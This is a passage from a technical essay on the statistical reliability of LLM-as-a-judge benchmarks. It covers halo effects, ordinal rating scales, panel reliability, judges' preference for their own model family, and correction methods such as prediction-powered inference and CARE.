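psychometric validity = (consistency + separation + 1 − overlap) ÷ 3.

Consistency, calculated as Cronbach's alpha, measures whether different prompts give similar results on the same criterion. Separation is high if each criterion follows its own underlying factor more closely than any other criterion's. Overlap compares the correlations between different criteria with the correlations within each criterion, so a value near 1 means that the criteria are almost indistinguishable. In one set of candidates, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 when averaged over the four judges, so five separate scores from these judges would have been largely redundant.

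### What a ranking conceals

Arena-Hard Auto publishes Elo-style ratings rather than these verdicts. To calculate the ratings, it converts the verdicts into wins and losses and counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one. After this conversion, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the rankings. The leaderboard therefore seems to follow the rubric almost perfectly, and its readers cannot see how often individual verdicts departed from it.

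Some of this improvement is a legitimate effect of averaging. If the unexplained part of each verdict is random, with a standard deviation of one level, its average over 500 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.04 levels. In that case, a judge can be erratic on single prompts and still rank the candidates well.

But a judge's preference that affects all of a candidate's answers, such as a preference for the candidate's style, does not average out. If it also raises the scores for correctness and completeness, the criteria will still predict the ranking. The 99.8% is consistent with either a sound ranking or one that mostly reflects style, so it cannot support the claim that the benchmark measures five things.

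### Halo

One reason criteria may overlap is the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of an answer affects scores that should be separate. A judge that gives an answer a high tone score for its friendly opening may also rate its coverage of a dispute as more balanced than it is. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the effect in ratings of people.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli used the many-facet Rasch model to predict each score, then calculated how strongly the differences between a judge's actual and predicted scores correlated across the five competencies. The correlation is higher when a judge who gives an essay more than predicted for grammar also tends to give it more than predicted for argument. It averaged 0.26 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

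Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that judges had more halo than people. Trained raters had correlations of 0.00–0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another, for a combined figure of 0.15. The judges exceeded this by slightly more than the 0.10 he had set in advance. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays under one rubric and the people had scored English essays under another, so he had eleven of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the people. The result reversed:

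| English essays | Judge models | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, the more affected of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as every judge. This does not establish that people are worse, because the human raters' figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when Sunkavalli added the judges to the model, although their ratings had not changed. With eleven judges and only two people in the model, the estimate of each essay's quality probably depends mostly on the judges. If people consistently value an essay more than the judges do, the model may count their shared view as halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. He also acknowledges that he might not have run the second comparison if the first had failed.

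### Scoring each criterion separately

Scoring each competency in a separate call, so that the judge never saw its other scores, roughly halved the halo effect. In Sunkavalli's test of six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with lower correlations for five of the six judges.

Separate calls also prevent earlier scores from influencing later ones. When a language model gives several scores in one output, each score becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output, and found that the earlier scores shifted the later ones. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo's coherence scores agreed less with experts' scores when coherence came later in the prompt's list of criteria. The order of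 the criteria can therefore affect a category mean even if the judge reads the same answer.

Scoring criteria separately seems to improve a candidate's profile of strengths and weaknesses more than its rank. When Feuer and colleagues did this, the scores changed dramatically but the candidates stayed in largely the same order. Separate calls also don't remove mistakes that judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested its judges on whole rubrics and on one criterion at a time, and its main conclusions about their overlapping errors held either way. It also reports that the cost rises by a much smaller factor than the number of requests. Separate scoring is therefore a reasonable default for a benchmark that publishes scores for individual criteria.

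### Good answers may be good on every criterion

Criteria can correlate without any halo effect, because a strong writer usually has better grammar and better arguments than a weak one. Before Sunkavalli controlled for the essays' overall quality, the correlations between competencies were 0.48–0.79 for the judges and 0.54–0.74 for the trained raters of the English essays. He attributes most of this correlation to real differences in ability.

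The same may be true of the correlations above 0.93 on Arena-Hard Auto. The candidates in that set ranged from OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, to GPT-4. A model that can hardly answer the question will lose on correctness, completeness and style, whichever judge is used. Candidates of similar quality would be a stricter test of whether the judges can tell the criteria apart.

A more direct test would change one feature of an answer and leave the rest alone. For example, adding a sentence that mocks the user but doesn't change what the answer covers should lower the tone score but not the coverage score. If both fall, tone is affecting the judge's coverage score.

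Merging highly correlated criteria can discard useful information. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria. The correlations between criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, with an average of about 0.60, and the paper estimates that the five reflect only two or three underlying qualities. Each criterion still added information about whether to accept a piece of work. Three did so mainly near the pass mark, where a low score on one criterion could block an attempt that was otherwise good enough.

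Likewise, one-sided coverage and dismissive language may usually occur together in political answers, but a polite answer that omits one side's main argument is still biased. Merging the two criteria makes sense for a rough ranking, but it would make polite but biased answers harder to find.

### Unequal steps on a rating scale

Even if a category measures one thing, averaging its scores assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Most rating scales are ordinal, which means that they give an order but not the distances between levels. Suppose a scale for one-sided coverage has these levels:

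1. The answer omits one side.
2. It mentions that side only in passing.
3. It explains both sides but argues one better.
4. It treats them almost equally.
5. It treats them equally.

Candidate x gets a 2 on half of its answers and a 5 on the other half, for a mean of 3.5. Candidate y gets a 3 on every answer, for a mean of 3. A reader may think that the step from 2 to 3, from mentioning a side to explaining it, is much larger than the others. If the five levels are worth 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 points, x averages 4 and y averages 5, so y ranks higher. The rubric gives no basis for choosing between the two spacings.

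*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards that treat ordinal scores as evenly spaced can get the direction of an effect wrong, and that more data cannot fix this. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which argues for ordinal methods in human–computer interaction research, cites work showing that averaging many ordinal ratings does not make the steps on the scale equal. The many-facet Rasch model does not need to assume equal steps.

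Some rankings do not depend on how the levels are spaced. If, for every level, candidate x has at least as many answers at or above it as candidate y, then y's average cannot exceed x's under any spacing that keeps the levels in order. Checking this requires only the counts at each level, not a statistical model.

Judges may also respond to the numbers assigned to rubric levels. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering, so that the description of the best answer had the lowest number, and then converted the scores back. A judge that followed only the descriptions would have given the same results. Agreement usually fell more than when the same judge repeated the original test.

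Judges often use only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared judges' ratings of the preferred and rejected answers in pairs. Preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, but two judges gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. A half-point difference between two category means may therefore be large compared with the range the judges use.

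### Equal means with different answers

Three candidates can have the same mean on a five-point scale and behave very differently:

| Candidate | Scores on 100 answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Answers scored 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 answers at 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| y | 50 at 1 and 50 at 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| z | 20 at each level | 3 | 1.4 | 40% |

Candidates x and y can have the same mean tone score even if x is lukewarm with everyone, while y is hostile to half of its users and warm to the rest. If y is hostile mainly to users on one side of politics, the mean doesn't show the political bias that a bias benchmark should detect.

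Averaging can hide even more when scores can be positive or negative. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning and negative numbers mean right-leaning, a candidate that scores +50 on immigration and −50 on taxes averages zero, the same as a candidate that is neutral on both. Averaging the absolute values would give 50 for the first candidate and 0 for the second.

The mean can also hide disagreement between judges. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) gives the example of a four-point scale where 2 means "disagree", 3 means "agree" and 4 means "strongly agree". If one judge gives a 2 and the other a 4, the average is "agree", which neither judge chose. The paper suggests that both the average and the separate views are useful in practice. An average is convenient for tracking a model over time, but a split between the judges may be the first sign that the rubric is unclear.

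Benchmarks also average human scores to make the labels they check their judges against. In the learner essays used in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 46.8% of the human averages fell exactly halfway between two levels, and the study rounded them up. Rounding them down would have lowered the average label by almost half a level and made the judges look less severe.

### Which scale should a judge use?

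Changing only the range of the scale can change what a judge measures. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models from different families score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The items came from six benchmarks, and twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items on all three scales.

If the scale did not matter, each judge's scores would match across the three scales after conversion to a common range. The scores nearly matched on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, where the intraclass correlation averaged 0.949 (1 is a perfect match). On MT-Bench, the average was only 0.740, and the smallest judge, Mistral 7B, had a correlation of 0.479. Open-ended judgments therefore seem to depend more on the scale than judgments about toxicity do.

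The models' average scores agreed best with people's average scores on the scale from 0 to 5, with a correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.840 for 0 to 100 and 0.805 for 0 to 10. This is weak support for always using 0 to 5, because the differences are small and the best scale varied, with 0 to 10 giving the highest agreement on MT-Bench. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found no simple rule about the number of levels. In its tests on dialogues, judges were somewhat more reliable with five levels than with three, but seven levels gave no consistent further gain.

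The more important warning from Li, Zhao and colleagues concerns reliability. With all six benchmarks pooled, the reliability of the model panel on the scale from 0 to 5 was 0.944, which looks excellent. The separate figures were much less even:

| Benchmark | What raters judge | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.953 | 0.963 |
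| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | 0.949 | 0.957 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended answers | 0.899 | 0.632 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 |

The comparison slightly favours people, because the averages include twelve people but only six models. Under the standard formula for adjusting panel size, six people would have reached about 0.82 on MT-Bench and 0.87 on SummEval, still well above the models. The exact figures are uncertain because each benchmark supplied only 25 items for this test.

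Pooling items from several benchmarks can raise reliability even if no benchmark is reliable on its own. Reliability is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. Suppose two equally large benchmarks each have a real variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, so each has a reliability of 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. If their average scores are 6 points apart, the pooled items have a real variance of 1 + 3² = 10, and the reliability rises to 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91, even though the judges are no better at telling items apart within either benchmark. A single reliability figure for bias, tone and alignment together could mislead in the same way.

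A low correlation does not always mean large errors. On MT-Bench, the models' average scores differed from the people's by 8.5% of the scale, compared with 13.0% on ToxiGen. But the correlation was much lower on MT-Bench, at 0.517 against 0.862, probably because the MT-Bench answers were too similar in quality.

### Hidden weights

Counting every item equally gives more weight to the topics with more items. Suppose candidate x scores 90 for even-handedness on economic questions and 60 on social ones, while candidate y scores 70 and 85. If three-quarters of the items are economic, x leads by 82.5 to 73.8. If three-quarters are social, y leads by 81.3 to 67.5. Which candidate leads depends on the mix of items, and the benchmark's designers may have chosen that mix simply because economic questions were easier to write.

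Equal weights for criteria can be just as misleading. If all candidates score between 88 and 90 for tone but between 40 and 80 for coverage, differences in their averages will mostly reflect coverage. The halo effect adds a weight that isn't in the rubric. If a good first impression raises three of five criterion scores, it influences three-fifths of the category mean.

### What to print beside a mean

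A category mean is much easier to interpret if the benchmark also reports:

- the exact version of every judge, the full rubric, the scale, and the number of judges from each candidate's family
- each judge's own mean for each candidate, with an error bar that states whether it covers the choice of judges
- the share of answers at every level of the scale
- the number of items and the mean for each topic
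- the correlations between criteria, and whether the judge scored them together or separately
- the reliability of each category on its own, next to the spread of its scores

For candidate a in the invented panel, this would mean reporting the judges' scores of 66, 70 and 80 beside their mean of 72, and marking the 66 as coming from the judge in a's own model family. Readers could then see that the judges disagree far more than one would guess from the three panel means of 72, 74 and 72.

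If a benchmark has trusted labels for some of its answers, Zhu recommends also reporting how often the judge accepts elements that are absent from an answer and how often it rejects elements that are present. In his test with short science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, so it overstated the quality of the answers. Five of the 130 lines in his checklists produced 25 of the 85 errors. Those lines would be the obvious ones to rewrite, but the judge's overall error rate and average score could not have identified them.

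## Which corrections work, and what do they leave?

Publishing each judge's scores reveals some of a panel's errors but does not correct them. Attempts to correct them include dropping some scores, estimating the judges' errors from human ratings, and looking for patterns in the scores alone. Some of these methods make the scores more accurate, but others only make the judges' scores more alike.

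### Excluding judges from scoring their own family

The simplest correction for family preference is to ignore a judge's scores for candidates from its own family. In the invented panel, this drops the scores of 66, 78 and 86 and leaves two judges for each candidate.

| | Candidate a | Candidate b | Candidate c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| Mean of all three judges | 72 | 74 | 72 |
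| Mean without the judge from the same family | 75 | 72 | 65 |
| The same, after adjusting for severity | 70 | 72 | 70 |

Excluding each judge's score for its own family's candidate removes the family bonus, but it wrongly puts candidate a ahead of candidate b, which the full panel had ranked in the right order. Candidate a loses its score from judge A, which is strict, and candidate c loses its score from judge C, which is lenient. The same judges no longer score every candidate, so differences in their severity don't cancel out.

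Adding 10 points to judge A's scores and subtracting 10 from judge C's before the exclusion gives the correct means of 70, 72 and 70. These adjustments can be estimated without the true scores by comparing two judges on a candidate unrelated to both. Judges B and C differ by 10 points on candidate a, and A and B differ by 10 on candidate c. The comparison shows only how strict the judges are relative to each other, so if all three were another 5 points too strict, every corrected mean would be 5 points too low, though the order would be right.

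To rank candidates, a benchmark can also compare each pair using only judges related to neither. Judge C scores b 2 points above a, judge B scores a and c equally, and judge A scores b 2 points above c. All three results are correct, but each relies on a single judge, so random errors would matter more in real data.

Excluding judges from scoring their own model family makes less difference on a large panel, as Zhao and colleagues found with 20 judges. Without exclusion, a judge on a panel of three supplies a third of the votes on its own family. Exclusion also doesn't remove any preference a judge has for similar models from other companies.

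The average used to measure a judge's bias should also exclude that judge, whose own score pulls the average towards it. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) calculates that including the judge shrinks the measured gap by 20% on a panel of five. In the invented panel, judge C scores candidate c 14 points above the mean of all three judges, but 21 points above the mean of the other two.

### Correcting a score with a small human-rated sample

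Excluding judges cannot remove an error that the whole panel shares. Prediction-powered inference can, because it uses a small number of human ratings to correct a large number of judge ratings. For one candidate, it might work like this:

1. The judge rates 2,000 answers and calls 90% of them even-handed.
2. People rate a random sample of 200 other answers from the same candidate, and the judge rates these too.
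3. People call 83% of the sample even-handed and the judge calls 91% even-handed, so the judge is 8 points too generous.
4. Subtracting the 8 points gives a corrected score of 82%.

As a formula,

corrected score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the sample.

Prediction-powered inference corrects for anything that shifts a candidate's average score, including the judge's severity, family preference and preference for markdown, and nobody has to identify the cause. It adjusts each candidate's score separately, so people have to rate answers from every candidate. The anchor essays that Sunkavalli used gave only one adjustment per judge, which leaves errors specific to a candidate in place. Prediction-powered inference does not correct the verdicts on individual answers.

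The corrected score is unbiased, but it still has random error:

variance = variance of judge's ratings ÷ N + variance of (judge's rating − human rating) ÷ n,

where N is the size of the large set and n the size of the sample. With a very erratic judge, the result can be less precise than the average of the 200 human ratings alone. A weighted version solves this by relying less on the judge when its ratings correlate weakly with people's.

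*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human ratings that would give an equally narrow interval without a judge. If the judge has rated far more answers than people have, the best weighting gives

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. With r = 0.6, 200 human ratings are worth about 310.

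### Why a judge can at most halve the ratings needed

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that r² cannot exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the candidate. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human ratings needed, however many answers it scores. The proof covers yes-or-no scores, and a slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives continuous scores.

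Suppose a candidate gives 5 biased answers in every 100, and the judge also makes 5 mistakes per 100. At best, the judge catches all 5 biased answers and wrongly flags 5 fair ones. Half of its flags are then false alarms, which limits r² to 0.47. At that r², 200 human ratings combined with the judge's give as precise an estimate as 380 human ratings alone.

A judge therefore saves less work as candidates improve. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own answers, it failed them on 6% of Anthropic's pairs of political prompts. If that rate is right, the limit applies if the judge disagrees with people on at least 6% of the pairs. That much disagreement seems likely, since even the Claude and GPT-5 judges disagreed with each other on 8% of pairs.

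Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in ratings were usually smaller in practice than the theory allows. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the judge more than halved the number of ratings needed only when it was a leading model judging much weaker ones.

The correction is needed even when the judge usually agrees with people. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with people on 92% of answers could overrate one candidate by 8 points and underrate another by 8, enough to reverse a true lead of almost 16 points. Large errors do occur in practice. When Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for MMLU, the order of the ten best models changed heavily, although 79% of its answers were right. A candidate more accurate than the judge loses credit wherever the candidate is right and the judge is wrong.

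The human ratings need to come from a random sample. If people rate only the answers on which judges disagree, the average correction may not fit the other answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests corrections on real data by revealing 5–40% of the human labels at random, and never fewer than 15. With very few ratings, the usual error-bar formula becomes unreliable, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* suggests intervals based on repeatedly resampling the data instead.

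A complicated correction may not be worth the effort. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple sample of answers for people to rate, grouped by the judge's scores. For instance, people might rate some answers that the judge scored low, some in the middle and some high. The benchmark would then weight each group by its share of all the answers.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a related method, design-based supervised learning, on four datasets of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference result than a small set of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better, but its performance varied more between datasets.

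### Estimating how often each judge is wrong

Having people rate every new model's answers takes a lot of time, so Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tried to reuse human ratings of older models' answers. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts checked the comments from six of the models, and checking five of those six took about 200 hours.

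Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge could approve nearly everything and still look accurate. Each method estimates what share of a model's comments are valid, and the table shows how far that estimate could be from the experts' figure.

| Method | Largest error (percentage points) |
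|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing unreadable verdicts | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression without human ratings | 15.8 |
| Regression with human ratings of five models | 1.2 |

Under the minority veto, four "invalid" votes out of 14 are enough to reject a comment. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's summary, reports an error of 2.8% for the veto and 14.8% for the majority vote. But software could not read or match 9.7% of the verdicts, and repairing many of these was enough to reduce the majority vote's error to 4.8%. The veto's main advantage is that it works almost as well without the repair as with it.

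The regression estimates each judge's error rates and works backwards from them:

share the judge passes = g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − u),

where g is the share of comments that are valid, t is the share of valid comments the judge passes, and u is the share of invalid comments it rejects. Take a judge with t = 0.96 and u = 0.25. It passes 93.9% of the comments from a model that is right 90% of the time, and 91.8% from a model that is right 80% of the time. A real gap of 10 points shrinks to 2.1, and the regression expands it again.

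Expanding the gap also magnifies errors. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every candidate, which would be false if the judge favored its own family. Suppose the judge above catches only 15% of the invalid comments from models in its family. If one of those models is right 90% of the time, the judge passes 94.9% of its comments, one point more than before, but the correction estimates that the model is right 94.8% of the time. Other judges on the panel would dilute this error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds error rates into its estimate, and includes a version that lets those rates vary between groups of answers.

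The two best results in the table are not directly comparable. The four-vote threshold's 2.8 is the largest of six errors, while the regression's 1.2 is the average error when each rated model is predicted from the other five. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same expert ratings they used to measure its error, so 2.8 is probably too low.

More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them. The regression can estimate how many such comments there are but can't identify them. An expert can establish whether a comment on a program is correct, but experts may disagree on subjective tasks, which Jain and colleagues leave to future work.

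### Choosing different judges for each answer

A benchmark could use only the judges likely to be right about a particular answer, instead of correcting every judge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, call this Jury-on-Demand. For each judge and criterion, they train a small model on human scores to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the human one. The model uses features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic. The system then picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to those with higher predictions.

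In tests on summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, the method used a pool of ten judges and agreed better with human scores than single judges or fixed panels did. Performance peaked at about five to eight judges per answer and declined slightly with more.

Because the system is trained on human scores, it is fitted to the raters' opinions and not merely to agreement between judges. If every judge in the pool is wrong, it has no good one to choose. As with self-exclusion, answers from different candidates may go to judges of different severity. Very strict or lenient judges should be chosen less often, because their scores are further from people's, but the system does not subtract the remaining differences in severity. Li, Wang and colleagues measured how well the scores ordered individual answers, so their results do not show whether a candidate's category mean becomes more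 accurate.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Corrections that need no human ratings are cheaper, but they need another target. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average of the judges' ratings. Ten models compared one another's answers, which gave each judge its own set of Elo ratings for the ten. A small neural network then learned to adjust how much each comparison changed the ratings, so that every judge's ratings moved closer to the average.

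On 100 new prompts, the correction reduced the spread between judges by 63.4% and raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. But the plain average of the uncorrected judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. Benchmark developers who can run all ten judges would therefore do better to average their ratings than to use one corrected judge.

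Judges that agreed more with each other were not always more accurate. The network normally receives a measure of how similar each answer is to the judge's own, which helps it detect self-preference. When Zhang and colleagues removed this measure, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with people fell to 0.510, lower than before any correction.

The paper's theoretical argument has the same gap. It treats the correction as moving every judge part of the way to the panel's average, and shows that this cannot increase the judges' total error, but the error may stay the same. If three judges score a candidate 4, 10 and 16 points too high, moving each halfway to the average changes the errors to 7, 10 and 13. The judges now agree more closely, but their average score is still 10 points too high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, the consensus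 is only a "bias average".

### Separating quality from shared errors

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) is meant to remove biases that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. It uses the way judges' scores rise and fall together to separate links between particular judges from influences on the whole panel. It treats the strongest panel-wide influence as quality and gives more weight to judges whose scores follow it closely.

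CARE has one version for numerical scores and another for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. Both used 11 to 20 small judges. On six datasets, the version for scores reduced error by 5% to 33% compared with plain averaging. The paper's headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, where the reduction relative to plain averaging was 9%. On six other datasets, made up of verdicts and preferences, the version for verdicts and preferences beat averaging on all six, while the version for scores did worse than averaging on three. On a toxicity dataset, accuracy rose from 69.0% with averaging to 74.9% with one version and 77.8% with the other.

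These gains are measured against human labels, so on those datasets CARE moved the panel towards people's views. On a new benchmark, this depends on whether quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If judges of political answers respond mostly to politeness, CARE would treat politeness as quality and give less weight to a judge that marks answers down for missing arguments. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest a small set of human-rated answers as a safeguard. Like any method based on correlations, CARE would also miss an error that shifts every score by the same amount.

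CARE does not fully remove even the biases it is designed to handle. Adding a fake citation to answers moved CARE's scores 72% as much as it moved the plain average, and adding emojis or decorative formatting moved them 74% as much.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates error rates from several imperfect measurements of the same texts. The method requires the measurements' errors to be independent of one another after accounting for features of the text, such as its difficulty. Judges on real panels often make the same mistakes, and the paper recommends methods that use human labels when independence is doubtful.

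### When comparisons can't reveal a preference

Developers sometimes try to estimate a judge's liking for a feature, such as markdown, from its verdicts and then subtract it. The usual model is

P(judge prefers a to b) = σ(quality of a − quality of b + c × [feature of a − feature of b]),

where the feature is 1 if an answer has markdown and 0 if it doesn't, c is the bonus for markdown, and σ turns a number into a probability, as in the formula for self-preference. The same problem arises here, because the model predicts the same verdicts whether answers with markdown are one unit better (c = 0) or no better (c = 1).

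Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that no number of comparisons can show how much of a judge's preference for a feature is bias and how much reflects quality. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every possible split between the two fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help. The corrected ranking therefore depends on an assumption, usually that the feature is unrelated to quality. The correction helped on LLMBar's misleading answer pairs but hurt on a set of news summaries.

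In a controlled test where the assumption was true, judges had to find the five best of 30 factual answers, some of which were padded with text that added no content. The correction raised the share of the best answers that five cheaper judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points, but it did not improve the results of leading models.

Benchmark designers can avoid relying on the assumption in two ways. They can show the judge the same content with and without the feature, as Soumik did with markdown, so that any difference must come from the judge. Or they can test whether the correction improves the judge's agreement with at least ten trusted ratings. Position bias is easier to correct, because designers can always swap the order of the two answers.

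### When can a ranking be recovered without human ratings?

A benchmark meant only to rank models may not need accurate scores. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out when judges' scores alone are enough to rank models correctly, assuming unlimited data, which removes random error.

For yes-or-no scores, one judge is enough to rank the candidates correctly if it does better than chance and its error rates are the same for every candidate. The equation from the Singapore study shows why. The judge there shrank a 10-point gap to 2.1 points, but the better model still came out ahead. If a judge's error rates differ only when it scores itself, the correct ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four candidates.

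With three or more levels, the ranking is in general not recoverable, even if the judge treats every candidate alike. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two candidates:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate x, as judged | 40 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Candidate y, as judged | 45 | 0 | 55 | 2.1 |
| Candidate x, if the judge lowers half of all true 2s to 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 2.2 |
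| Candidate y, under the same assumption | 45 | 0 | 55 | 2.1 |

Candidate y is better if the judge is always right, but candidate x is better if the judge scores middling answers too harshly. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which candidate is better.

Anthropic's even-handedness test uses yes-or-no verdicts, which helps with correction. But the Claude and GPT-5 judges disagreed most about Llama 4, which suggests that at least one judge's error rates varied across the models being tested. OpenAI's political-bias score has many levels, so its ranking depends on stronger assumptions.

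Vossler and colleagues also built a statistical model to test how much a ranking depends on such assumptions. When they allowed judges' error rates to vary widely between candidates, the rankings on three benchmarks, including MT-Bench, hardly changed. The correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and to 0.86 on a set of olympiad maths problems. Rankings were more stable when the candidates' scores were farther apart.

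The model improved the error bars much more than the ranking. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rank for 89% of candidates, compared with 56% for intervals that accounted only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.916 with the true ranking, no better than the 0.922 from simple averaging. On the olympiad problems, its intervals were still too narrow and contained the true rank only 74% of the time.

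### What changes when people disagree?

Prediction-powered inference still estimates a well-defined quantity when people disagree. If a randomly chosen reader rates each answer in the sample, the corrected score estimates the average share of readers who would call the candidate's answers even-handed.

Disagreement among readers makes a judge less useful, because even a perfect judge cannot predict what one reader will say. Suppose that for half of the answers, 80% of readers see bias, and for the other half, 20% do. A judge that always gives the majority view has a correlation of only 0.6 with a single reader's ratings, so it would reduce the number of human ratings needed by about a third.

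The correction also leaves open whose ratings to use. For answers like the one that 10% of left-leaning and 60% of right-leaning readers called one-sided, the corrected score could be 10%, 60% or something in between, and any of these would have a narrow error bar with enough ratings. Correcting the score separately for each group requires a sample of ratings from each.

Methods based on error rates have a harder problem because they assume that every answer has one true label. If readers reasonably disagree about an answer, it's unclear whether a judge that passes it has made a mistake. Forcing raters to choose a single label would only hide the disagreement. Jain and colleagues suggest adding a model of how human raters disagree, but have not tested one.

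A correction that pulls judges together may also remove a legitimate view. If one judge in ten objects to an answer and 40% of readers would share the objection, moving that judge towards the others takes the panel further from the range of human opinion. The minority veto gives objections more weight, since a few are enough to fail an answer. In the Singapore study, expert ratings showed how many objections to require. For political bias, the number also depends on how much weight the benchmark's designers want to give a minority of readers.
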